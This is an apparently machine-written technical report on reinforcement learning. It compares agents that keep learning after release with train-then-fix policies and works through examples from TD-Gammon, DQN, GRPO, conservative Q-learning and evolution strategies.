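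Exploration is different, because the dilemma between exploring and exploiting exists only if outcomes during learning count. Suppose the commuter's usual route always takes 30 minutes. She has never tried the other route, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it always takes 25 minutes and a four-in-five chance that it always takes 40. Trying it once would add an average of $0.8\times10-0.2\times5=7$ minutes to her journey. If it turns out to be faster, she saves 5 minutes on every later journey, so the expected saving is $0.2\times5=1$ minute per later journey. She should therefore try it only if she expects to make more than seven journeys afterwards. With a good simulator of the roads, she would try the route there and avoid the expected seven-minute loss. If roads change, a real commuter can't settle the question permanently, since the slower route may be the faster one next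 year.

### A research programme without a training phase

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) propose a research programme based on online learning. They describe the problem of AI as "the online maximization of reward" by an agent that never stops sensing and acting, has limited computing power and may share its world with other agents. They acknowledge that this runs against current practice, which they say often relies on offline learning and prepared training sets.

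Their main design rule is *temporal uniformity*, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment the same. If the agent learns at all, it learns at every step, and no reward counts more or less because of when it arrives. Under this rule, the text suggester would update itself after every suggestion, from its first day and for years afterward, instead of practising for months before a release. It could learn more slowly about things that seemed stable, but it would have to be able to speed up again when they changed. Sutton and colleagues call the rule partly a self-imposed discipline and accept that there may be good reasons to break it.

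The plan has twelve steps, which lead from simple prediction to complete agents that plan with a learned model of the world. In the first step, a linear predictor has to track a target that drifts over time. Ordinary gradient descent works reasonably well here, but an expert has to choose the step size. Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to choose it instead, separately for each input. This would remove some of the hidden tuning that makes published learning curves look better than an agent's real first attempt. In the second step, the learner has to invent new features without performing worse in the meantime.

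In the 2026 interview Sutton called this second step almost the most important, since the ability to keep training deep networks would unlock the rest. His former student Khurram Javed, with whom he has founded a company called Oak Lab to build such agents, said that what was missing was an algorithm and not just infrastructure. So the people who argue most strongly for agents that never stop learning agree that nobody yet has a satisfactory general way to build one. (They also now have a commercial interest in the idea, although Sutton held it long before the company existed.)

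Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made the bolder prediction that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human text. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the start of this era to 2024 and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising with a formal proof checker. Turing Post lists four features that Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to have: a lifelong stream of experience, actions in the world, rewards that come from the environment, and ways of reasoning that needn't resemble human ones. Sutton presented the same shift to a general audience in a talk recorded in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

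AlphaProof supports only part of this. It is good evidence that a system can learn things from its own attempts that it couldn't learn from human examples. But a failed proof wastes only computing time, so AlphaProof's practice was offline optimisation in Demski's sense, like a Go program's games against itself. It provides very little evidence on whether an agent should keep learning once people depend on it.

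Sutton and Javed don't object to preparation. Javed said in the interview that developers can train a model as much as they like beforehand, and that his only big disagreement is with stopping when people start to use it. Sutton expects engineers to copy experienced robots rather than teach each new one from scratch, and then to let every copy keep learning. Their case therefore needs a reason why even very thorough preparation can't be enough.

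### A world too big for any agent

Their reason is the *Big World Hypothesis*, which Javed and Sutton set out in a short 2024 paper. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents, and no agent can hold a full model of all the others' minds as well as its own. Every agent therefore has to rely on crude approximations. It does best if it fits them to the part of the world it is currently in and refits them when it moves on.

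*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an agent that can't represent the true state of its world can't represent the value of that state either, and has no hope of finding an optimal policy. The paper also criticises the traditional approach for emphasising what training produces and overlooking how the agent behaves while it learns, which amounts to judging agents by simple regret alone.

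The argument holds even if the world doesn't change. Suppose an agent predicts the commuter's journey time but can store only one number and can't see the calendar. The journey takes 30 minutes in term time and 20 in the holidays, in alternating blocks of 60 days, forever. If the agent must fix its number in advance, its lowest possible average error is 5 minutes, which it can get by always predicting 25. If it instead moves its number a tenth of the way towards each day's result, its error after a switch is about 10 minutes, then 9, then 8.1, and averages about 1.7 over the block. The schedule never changes, but the agent can't store it, so it does better by continuing to learn. An agent with a calendar and room for two numbers could stop learning after a year.

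If the journey instead alternates daily between 30 and 20 minutes, the agent that keeps adjusting is always correcting for the previous day's result. Its average error is about 5.3 minutes, slightly worse than the 5 minutes it would get by always predicting 25. So this kind of learning isn't justified just because an agent is too small for its world. The recent past must also be a better guide to what comes next than a fixed summary of everything so far.

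Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, studied a related trade-off. They scored learners by average error over a whole lifetime, an online standard, and compared two extremes with the same computation per update. One learner trains on a mixture of everything it has seen, while the other starts afresh on each new task. Neither is always better. Old experience speeds up learning when the future resembles the past, but it also biases the result if it conflicts with the current task. In that case, the faster start can outweigh the bias on a short task but not on a long one. An agent with unlimited computation could keep everything and still adapt, so the trade-off exists only because resources are limited.

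### What "never stop learning" means

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field's standard mathematics hides all this. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Every such process, in its standard form, has at least one optimal fixed policy. This makes it natural to think of learning as a search that ends when the agent finds that policy, as with a program that masters backgammon or Go. Abel et al. call this the dogma of "learning as finding a solution" and want to replace it with learning as adaptation.

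*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2024) doesn't define adaptation exactly, as Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Hamidi and Deacon see adaptation as a different kind of search rather than the opposite of search. They would model it partly on biological evolution, which keeps producing new forms of life without aiming at a final one.

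*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) does, however, give a precise definition of an agent that never stops learning, and it too uses the idea of search. The definition starts with a set of basic policies $\Lambda_B$, called the *agent basis*. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be one member. A learning rule picks which member to use next, based on everything that has happened so far. The search ends if the agent settles on one member for good, and an agent whose search can never end is a continual learner.

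Now let $v(\lambda,e)$ be the performance of agent $\lambda$ in environment $e$, and let $\Lambda$ be all the agents under consideration. The best ones are

$$\Lambda^*=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}v(\lambda,e).$$

The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if no agent in $\Lambda^*$ ever settles on a member of $\Lambda_B$. Informally, it is continual "if the best agents never stop learning".

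Abel and colleagues illustrate this definition with a small world that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, and the agent can't see which one it is in. Over 250 runs, an agent with a constant step size earned more reward on average than one whose step size shrank to zero. They call the result unsurprising, which is fair because they built the world so that no single policy suits all its versions. The experiment doesn't show how often real problems are like this.

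A more serious difficulty is that whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. If the basis for the commuter's predictor is the set of all fixed numbers, the agent that moves a tenth of the way each day never settles, so it is a continual learner. But we could also count "move a tenth of the way each day" as one basic policy. Then the agent has used the same policy since its first day and has never learned anything, even though its behaviour is identical. The 2023 paper proves that, except in a special case, any continual problem becomes non-continual under some other basis.

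The paper argues in its defence that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary reference point, and that in practice the choice is somewhat limited because designers can build only certain networks and use only certain learning rules. I see no reason to doubt this when it's obvious whether a network's weights change.

The choice of basis matters more for language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them but whose answers depend on the conversation so far. Such a model has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible weight settings, but if the basis is a set of policies that ignore earlier messages, the model constantly switches between them. Sutton uses the weights as the basis. When his interviewers mentioned memory and learning within a conversation, he replied that the weights never change.

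### The argument against train-then-fix

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, apply the definition to systems in use. They coin the name *train-then-fix* for the usual practice and trace it through the field's history, from TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing itself and then competed with a fixed policy, to the controllers of stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. In their view, freezing worked in these cases because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or because nobody used the system widely or long enough for conditions to drift from those it was trained on.

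Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many agents can't reach an optimal policy, because none fits inside them or because finding one would take too much time, data or computation.
2. Some of these agents still receive a reward signal after release. Behdin and colleagues call this situation *measurable deployment*.
3. After release, such an agent keeps meeting conditions for which its current policy is inadequate.
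4. The best agents would use the reward signal to keep improving, so they would never stop learning. By the 2023 definition, the problem is therefore continual.
5. Developers should therefore use continual-learning methods for it.

The third premise rests on four sources of non-stationarity, all of which could affect the text suggester. The suggester's own actions can change its world if writers who accept its suggestions begin to write like it. The world also changes by itself as new words and topics appear. The goal can change, for instance if the company decides suggestions should be shorter. And sooner or later somebody will write a kind of document the program has never seen.

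The paper exempts systems that have nothing left to learn, such as a 2007 checkers program whose developers had solved the game. It also exempts systems without a usable reward signal. In a factory, sensors around a robot vacuum cleaner may measure how well it is doing, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback.

The four kinds of change don't determine whether a problem is continual, although they get most of the attention. In the paper's formalism, every action adds to the agent's history and no history ever occurs twice, which is also true of the checkers program. A fixed policy can also respond to change. A thermostat, for example, doesn't have to learn anything when winter comes. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which an agent that kept adjusting beat one that converged, even though the environment was stationary. Their test for any system is whether it can reach an optimal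 policy in practice, so the first premise, the Big World Hypothesis in practical form, is what separates the text suggester from the checkers program.

Their experiment tests a fixed policy that lacks information it needs. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while rust builds up in the joint. It observes the pendulum's position and speed but not the friction. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, and the researchers saved a frozen copy of its policy every 30,000 steps. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one they got worse, because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint needs. The pattern held across 30 runs. But the comparison didn't include a policy trained in advance on many levels of friction, or one that engineers retrained from time to time, which are the alternatives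 a company would consider.

The recommendation also doesn't follow directly from the fourth premise. Even if the *best possible* agent never stops learning, an agent with today's algorithms won't necessarily do better if it keeps learning. The one-number predictor did worse than a fixed guess when journey times alternated daily, because its learning rule didn't suit the pattern. The recommendation therefore needs a further premise, that some available learning method gains more than it loses along the way. Behdin and colleagues support this with practical experience at Cursor and the ride-hailing company Lyft, rather than with the definition.

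The reward signal has to be right as well. The paper limits its claim to signals that developers can trust, and gives click-through rates as an example of reliable feedback. But it also gives a recommendation system that changes its users' preferences as an example of an agent altering its world. A higher click-through rate could mean that such a system has learned what people like or that it has changed their preferences. Changing goals are also a problem. If the company decides it wants shorter suggestions, the text suggester can't learn this from which suggestions writers accept, so someone has to rewrite the reward first.

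### Retraining is also a way of learning

The obvious objection is that companies already retrain their systems when performance drops. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule. If a company retrains its model every month for as long as it operates, the company and the model together never settle on a final policy, so they already count as a continual learner. Showing that a problem is continual therefore doesn't establish whether the company should update its model monthly, hourly or after every interaction.

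How often to update is partly a question of cost. Suppose a frozen policy loses \$10 on the first day after training, \$20 on the second, and so on, and that each retraining costs $c$ dollars and restores it fully. If the daily loss grows by $d$ dollars a day, retraining every $T$ days costs about

$$\frac{dT}{2}+\frac{c}{T}$$

dollars a day, which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2c/d}$. With $d=10$ and a retraining cost of \$2,000, the best interval is 20 days and the total cost is \$200 a day. If retraining costs only \$20, the best interval is 2 days and the total falls to \$20 a day. On this simple model, continual learning is what retraining turns into as updates become very cheap. A company with a slowly drifting problem and expensive tests before each release would be right to wait.

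The paper's practical advice is close to this. It tells developers to ask whether their system still receives feedback, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is "costly, slow, or insufficient". It says they are giving up performance by fixing the policy, but only if all three are true. This is much more modest than the claim that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual.

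What remains of the disagreement is mostly about who decides on an update. In ordinary retraining, people notice the problem, choose the data and start the process. Behdin and colleagues want the agent to work out for itself when and how to change, since people may not know enough to decide well, for example when a robot explores another planet. Javed made a similar argument when an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. He replied that engineers presumably had to compare the simulator with the real world and repair it several times. The learning from reality did take place, but the engineers did it, and he would rather the agent built and corrected its own model. (Whether it is wise to take people out of this loop is a separate question, which also depends on how much harm a bad update could do.)

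Even Cursor only partly meets this standard. It updates its model far more often than most companies do, but its engineers still designed the reward and the release cycle, and each update combines data from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient, because he would like to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. Retraining on pooled data can't easily give him that. If every customer's copy is to have its own weights and keep improving, most decisions about when to update it would have to be automatic, because a company could hardly assign engineers to make them for each copy.

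## The case for using reinforcement learning to produce a finished agent

A company that trains a policy once, tests it and gives every customer the same frozen copy doesn't have to decide when each copy should update. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gave an early version of the argument for this approach. A computer can simulate as many games of backgammon as a learner needs, whereas a program that learns to trade may have only a limited record of past prices. He concluded that researchers would at first make the best progress on problems that a computer could simulate completely or almost completely.

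This argument can hold even in a complex world, but only if mistakes do much less harm before release than after it. Suppose the text suggester has to make a million bad suggestions before it becomes useful. In the replay simulator, these use only computing time. If each one instead takes a second of a real writer's attention, they take up about 278 hours, and many writers would turn the program off before it improved.

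### Why engineers freeze the weights

Training in simulation can greatly reduce the real-world practice a robot needs, even if the simulator is imperfect. Behdin and colleagues, who argue against frozen policies, report that research on moving policies from simulation to reality cut the real attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000. At ten seconds an attempt, one arm would need 14 hours instead of 67 days.

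Engineers can also prepare a policy for the simulator's mistakes. In *domain randomization*, they vary the friction, mass and lighting between practice runs so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions, which they hope includes the real ones. If the policy also has a short memory, it can detect a stiff joint from the way the arm responds and push harder, without any change to its weights. Behdin and colleagues object that such methods still assume engineers can close the gap between simulation and reality during training. This is true, but the assumption may be good enough for a machine with a limited working life.

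When practice is easy to get, engineers have a reason to train an agent well before release, and Javed, who wants agents to keep learning, accepts this. But they need further reasons to stop the learning at release.

One reason is that test results stay valid for longer. Suppose a policy completes 3,000 realistic trial runs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, it would have had only a 5% chance of doing so ($0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$), so the engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. That figure applies to the weights they tested, under conditions like those of the test. If the policy then updates itself, they have to test it again or trust that the update did no harm. (Whether a frozen policy is also safer overall depends on what happens when conditions change.)

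Training a model also takes more memory than running it. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training it in a common way takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 64 gigabytes, because the computer must also store a gradient, a more precise copy of each weight, and two running averages that control the size of each update. A laptop that can run the frozen model may therefore be unable to train it.

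A frozen policy doesn't need a reward signal after release. A developer can train a model on mathematics problems with known answers and then sell it to people whose problems have no answer key. A continual learner would need another source of rewards for those problems, perhaps users who can't tell whether the answer is right.

Finally, one customer usually provides too little feedback to learn much from. In the sign-up page example, 275 trials per design were enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points fairly reliably. Detecting a difference of one point takes about a hundred times as many. A writer who sees 200 suggestions a day would need nine months to provide that many trials, while a company with a large user base could collect them almost at once. This is a reason to pool data, but pooling doesn't require freezing the weights. Cursor pools its data and still updates every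 few hours. But once all customers share one set of weights, the company can test each new set before anyone receives it.

### From backgammon to Dota 2

TD-Gammon, which Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, set the pattern for this use of reinforcement learning. Its neural network took a backgammon position and estimated the chances of each possible result. The program scored every position it could move to and picked the best. Starting from random weights, it played both sides of each game. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between people.

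The program learned after every move, using the rule

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k .$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $Y_t$ for the predicted result at move $t$, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ for the direction to change the weights to raise the prediction at move $k$. The difference $Y_{t+1}-Y_t$ is the same kind of TD error as the commuter's. The sum applies the correction to earlier predictions too, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks it with each move back. With $\lambda=0.7$, for example, the prediction from three moves earlier gets $0.7^3$, or about a third, of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

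TD-Gammon learned the way an agent in the middle of its life would have to learn, although nobody cared how it did in its training games. According to the course notes *TD-Gammon*, it played 1.5 million of them, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 400 years.

In late 1991, the first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's top players. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Dice strongly affect results over so few games, and Tesauro acknowledged that tests against people usually allow only a few dozen. Changes in how experts played provided better evidence. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played the same risky move on certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different move higher, a few players tried it in tournaments, and within a few years almost everyone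 had switched.

They trusted the program because it could play out each option thousands of times with different dice. A frozen policy suits this job because the same version of the program plays every game in the comparison. If the program kept learning during the analysis, a difference in results between two options might come partly from changes in the program.

The other famous game-playing systems also stopped learning before they performed. The table lists the 2015 version of DQN, which played Atari games, and the version of the Go program AlphaGo that its developers described in January 2016. They trained AlphaGo further before it beat Lee Sedol that March.

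| System | What its developers trained | Amount of training | What happened during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | A network that judges backgammon positions | 1.5 million games against itself | Fixed weights, with a separate formula for doubling the stakes |
| DQN | A separate network for each Atari game, which rates each joystick action from the screen | About 38 days of play per game | Fixed weights, with 5% random actions |
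| AlphaGo | Networks that propose moves and judge positions | About three weeks on human games, one day of self-play and one week of learning to judge positions | Fixed weights, with a new search before every move |
| OpenAI Five | A policy for the team game Dota 2 | 10 months | Fixed weights |

In AlphaGo, the policy trained by reinforcement learning was an intermediate product. The developers first trained a network to imitate human players, then improved a copy of it through self-play. The improved copy won most of its games against the original, and the developers used it to generate millions of games from which another network learned to judge positions. During play, AlphaGo's search still took its move suggestions from the original network, which worked better there, probably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

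An agent with fixed weights can still optimise during play. AlphaGo, for example, was a controller that searched before every move, like Demski's chess program.

OpenAI Five trained for so long that its developers didn't want to start again whenever they changed something. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the "surgery" tools they built to change the system and resume training with little loss of performance. They used these tools about once every two weeks, or roughly 20 times in 10 months. In a live product, each of those changes would have put paying users at risk.

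In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. The public games tested a frozen policy in a way that the championship match couldn't, because thousands of strangers could look for weaknesses that the program couldn't correct. But the trial lasted just a few days, so it is weak evidence of how well a frozen policy would perform over years of use.

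### How DQN gave up learning step by step

TD-Gammon updated its network on each move as it happened. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, contrasts its own method with this approach.

DQN learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the method, called Q-learning, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

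$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

An agent that learns step by step updates on each experience once and then discards it. With a deep network this causes two problems, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). Successive experiences are very similar, so training on them in order may damage what the network has learned about other parts of the task. The agent also learns only once from each rare and important event.

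DQN stores its experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it, so each sample mixes different stages of many games, and a rare event can appear in several samples. The rewards from those old games no longer matter in themselves. They are only training data, which the agent can process in any order.

The 2015 version of DQN kept the last million steps and drew 32 of them for an update after every four new steps. Each experience therefore contributed to about eight updates before it dropped out of the buffer. But its chance of being selected in any one draw was only 32 in a million, so an average of about 31,000 updates, or 125,000 steps of play, passed before DQN first learned from it. That is more than two hours at 15 steps a second. An animal that took that long to learn from its first encounter with a predator would be in danger, but the delay does no harm in an Atari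 simulator.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* improved on uniform random sampling by drawing some experiences more often, mainly those the network had predicted badly. DQN with this change beat the original DQN on 41 of 49 games. Prioritised sampling recovers some of the responsiveness lost with uniform sampling, but the agent still doesn't learn from events in the order they happen.

The 2015 version also had a *target network*, which deals with another kind of instability. The target in Q-learning comes from the network's own predictions, so an update can move the target as well as the estimate. Suppose the network values the current screen at 10 and the next one at 12, with no reward or discounting in between. The update should move 10 towards 12. But the two screens look almost the same, so when the first estimate rises to 10.2, the second may rise to 12.2. The gap is still 2, so the next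 update raises both estimates again, although the agent has scored no points.

DQN therefore calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshed only once every 10,000 updates. In the example, the target now stays at 12 while the estimate moves towards it, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.8. The target may still be wrong, but the delay lets the network learn from other samples, including those with real rewards, before its new predictions become the next targets.

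Both techniques rely on old information staying useful. It does in Atari games, because the rules are the same after a million steps. If the rules changed, the buffer would fill the training samples with experience from the old rules, and the target network would slow the system's adaptation further.

### Language models and group-relative policy optimisation

Developers of language models have taken a different route, which drops the value function altogether. A common method is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, describe it as a standard part of language-model training since its use in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. One round works like this:

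1. The current model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program grades each answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct one.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean grade from each grade and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. After many such rounds, the developers test saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and release one.

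The number from the third step is the *advantage*,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\delta},$$

where $R_i$ is the grade of answer $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so a correct answer gets $(1-0.5)/0.5=+1$ and a wrong one gets $-1$. The table compares this group with two others, leaving out $\delta$.

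| Grades | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training reinforces a correct answer to a hard question more strongly than a correct answer to an easy one, and a group in which all the answers are correct contributes nothing to the update. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of four answers will have identical grades. These groups waste only computing time, since nobody is waiting for the answers. Developers can reduce this waste by choosing problems that the model solves only some of the time.

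For the update, let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

over the answers. The clip function limits the ratio to a range around 1, for example from 0.8 to 1.2 when $\epsilon=0.2$. Suppose several updates on the same group have already made a correct answer 1.3 times as likely. With an advantage of +1, the expression is $\min(1.3,1.2)=1.2$, and it stays at 1.2 if the ratio rises further, so this answer no longer pulls the weights in any direction. If the ratio belongs to a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the expression is $\min(-1.3,-1.2)=-1.3$, and the update still pushes its probability down. The clip thus removes the incentive to move too far on old answers without preventing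 a correction.

Earlier methods usually trained a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and compared each result with that prediction. GRPO compares each result with the group's average instead, which saves the memory a critic would need. But this works only because the model can attempt the same question several times from an identical starting point. A writer can't judge several suggestions that way, because they will remember the first when they consider the others.

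The method is also slower to assign credit than TD learning. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model makes a useless detour and still reaches the right result, the update reinforces the detour too. The model can learn that detours don't help only from the average over many answers. As in Monte Carlo learning, it has to finish an answer before it learns anything from it.

Despite this, short training can bring large gains. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a companion model, R1-Zero, that was trained with GRPO without first being trained on worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes a run of just 170 updates, on fewer than 4,000 automatically checked problems, that raised its largest model's score on the same competition from 70.1 to 85.1. That model had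 already been trained on long worked solutions, so reinforcement learning was the last part of a much longer training process. Both companies then published the models' weights, and everyone who downloaded a given model received an identical copy.

An experiment by Hoy and colleagues shows why it helps developers to be able to check a model before they release it. They trained a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using 200 examples for each. When they trained it on a single task, GRPO raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5% on an arithmetic puzzle and from 63.4% to 74.9% on chemistry questions.

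They also gave the model two tests unrelated to the training tasks. Over the four tasks, its general knowledge score rose slightly, from 77.5% to 78.3%. Its score for following instructions rose from 79.7% to 81.7% over the first three tasks, then fell to 78.4% after the last, which was reading comprehension. Some of that drop may be chance, but a developer who saw it could release the checkpoint from before the last task or repeat the task with different settings. If the same model had been learning while in public use, its users would have received the drop along with the improvement in reading.

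### Learning from a log alone

In fixed-dataset RL, the learner has only recorded data and cannot practise even in a simulator. It can still produce a better policy than any in the data. Suppose some patients got the right treatment in the first week and the wrong one in the second, while others got the wrong one first and the right one second. No patient got the right treatment in both weeks, but a learner that estimates the value of each decision can combine the right first-week treatment with the right second-week one.

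A learned value function tends to overrate actions that are missing from the log. For example, suppose doctors always gave a certain kind of patient drug A, with an average benefit of 6 points. Five other drugs would each bring 5, but the log contains no trials of them in these patients, so the network has to estimate their benefits from other patients. If the estimates are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 2 points, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the five drugs looks better than drug A, and the highest of the five estimates averages about 7.3. A learner that picks the drug with the highest estimate will usually switch from the best drug to a worse one, because it favours drugs whose benefits were overestimated.

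An agent that could act would soon try the drug, see a benefit of about 5, and lower its estimate, but a learner with only a log never gets that result. Q-learning also spreads the error, because it uses the highest estimate in each state as part of the target for the state before. The inflated estimate of 7.3 therefore makes earlier decisions that lead to this kind of patient look better.

Conservative methods correct for this by lowering the value of actions that the data don't support. A well-known example is *conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Levine and two colleagues introduced in 2020. In its common form it adds a penalty to the usual training error for each state $s$ and action $a$ in the log:

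$$c\left[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\right].$$

The sum runs over all possible actions, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in that state, so the penalty is large when some other action has a much higher estimate than the one the doctor took.

Suppose there are only two drugs, A, with an estimate of 6, and B, which is untried, with an estimate of 7.3. B's share of the sum is $e^{7.3}/(e^{6}+e^{7.3})$, or about 79%. Gradient descent on the penalty lowers B's estimate in proportion to that share and raises A's by the same amount. A's estimate soon stops rising because the log contains real results for A, and the ordinary training error pulls the estimate back towards 6. The log has no results for B to counter the penalty, so B's estimate keeps falling. Once it is 3 points below A's, B's share is under 5% and the penalty barely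 lowers its estimate any further.

The drawback is that the learner will reject B even if B is the better drug. This caution makes sense for a finished policy, for the same reason that the algorithm by Huang and colleagues subtracts its margin of uncertainty when it outputs a policy.

Fixed-dataset RL therefore keeps some advantages of train-then-fix and loses others. Training harms nobody, and the hospital can copy the finished policy to every ward. But without a simulator, the hospital can't test the policy properly before using it on patients. It can only estimate from the log how the policy would have done, and the log is least informative where the policy differs from the doctors. Engineers with an accurate simulator have little reason to accept this limitation, but for those without one, the alternative may be to experiment on patients.

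### Which online features remain

These systems still use many of the methods developed for agents that learn as they act, but some of the methods, most clearly exploration, now have a different purpose. Exploration is just a way to get varied data, and the reward lost to it during training doesn't matter. Tesauro thought the dice provided this variety for TD-Gammon by leading it into positions it would not otherwise have reached. He warned that in a game without dice, a program could settle into a terrible strategy that looked fine because it only played against itself. DQN started with completely random actions and reduced them to one in ten. GRPO gets its variety from the random choice of words. It learns from differences between the answers in a group, so it can't learn from a group of identical answers.

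Incremental updates also remain useful, because a better policy gets into situations that a worse one never reaches. A beginner at backgammon can't practise the endings of well-played games. But the updates no longer have to follow each action immediately. DQN could learn from a step hours after it happened, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw no visible loss of performance when their language model learned from answers up to 100 updates old.

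Discounting has lost more of its original purpose. If an agent runs forever, its total future reward may be infinite, and a discount factor below 1 keeps it finite. Atari games end, and the DQN team reported plain scores, but they still trained DQN with $\gamma=0.99$. A point scored 100 steps later, less than seven seconds of play, therefore counted for only 37% of a point scored now, which is not how players value points. The discount made the predictions easier to learn by shortening the period they had to cover, so it had become another setting to tune. TD-Gammon's rule had no discount, and GRPO in its usual form has none either, because each answer gets a single grade at the end.

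GRPO drops the value function and discounting, and it learns only after a rollout ends. It still calculates how each word's probability depends on the weights, and uses this to make good answers more likely. Even this calculation may not be essential, since Hoy and colleagues got similar accuracy from evolution strategies, a black-box method that doesn't use it.

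## Does reinforcement learning beat black-box search when only the final policy counts?

*Evolution strategies*, the black-box method that matched GRPO in the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, runs slightly altered copies of a policy and moves the weights towards the copies with the highest total scores. Most reinforcement learning methods also use when each reward arrives, because this helps to show which actions earned it. An agent needs that information if it has to improve during its lifetime, but a developer who only wants a finished policy can wait for the total score.

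This fits Demski's remark that black-box search's successes are unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why black-box search beats reinforcement learning on some problems and loses on others when only the final policy counts.

### Noise in the actions or noise in the weights

Both methods have to try something new to find out what works, and they differ in where they add the randomness. *Policy gradient* methods, the family that includes GRPO, keep the weights fixed during a rollout and randomise the actions. Evolution strategies randomise the weights once, before the rollout starts. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two resulting estimates of the direction of improvement, which in this report's notation are

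$$\nabla J_{\text{actions}}=\mathbb{E}\left[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\right],\qquad \nabla J_{\text{weights}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right].$$

$R$ is the total reward of a rollout with $T$ steps. In the second formula, $\varepsilon$ contains one random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes to the weights. Using the first formula requires knowing how the probability of each action depends on the weights, while the second requires only the altered weights and their scores.

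Suppose a simulated robot has a policy with just two weights, currently 1.0 and 0.5, and its score is the distance it walks. With $\sigma=0.1$, the algorithm draws two random directions and tries each of them forwards and backwards:

| $\varepsilon$ | Weights tried | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 0.55) | 10.3 m |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 0.45) | 9.7 m |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 0.6) | 9.6 m |
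| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 0.4) | 10.4 m |

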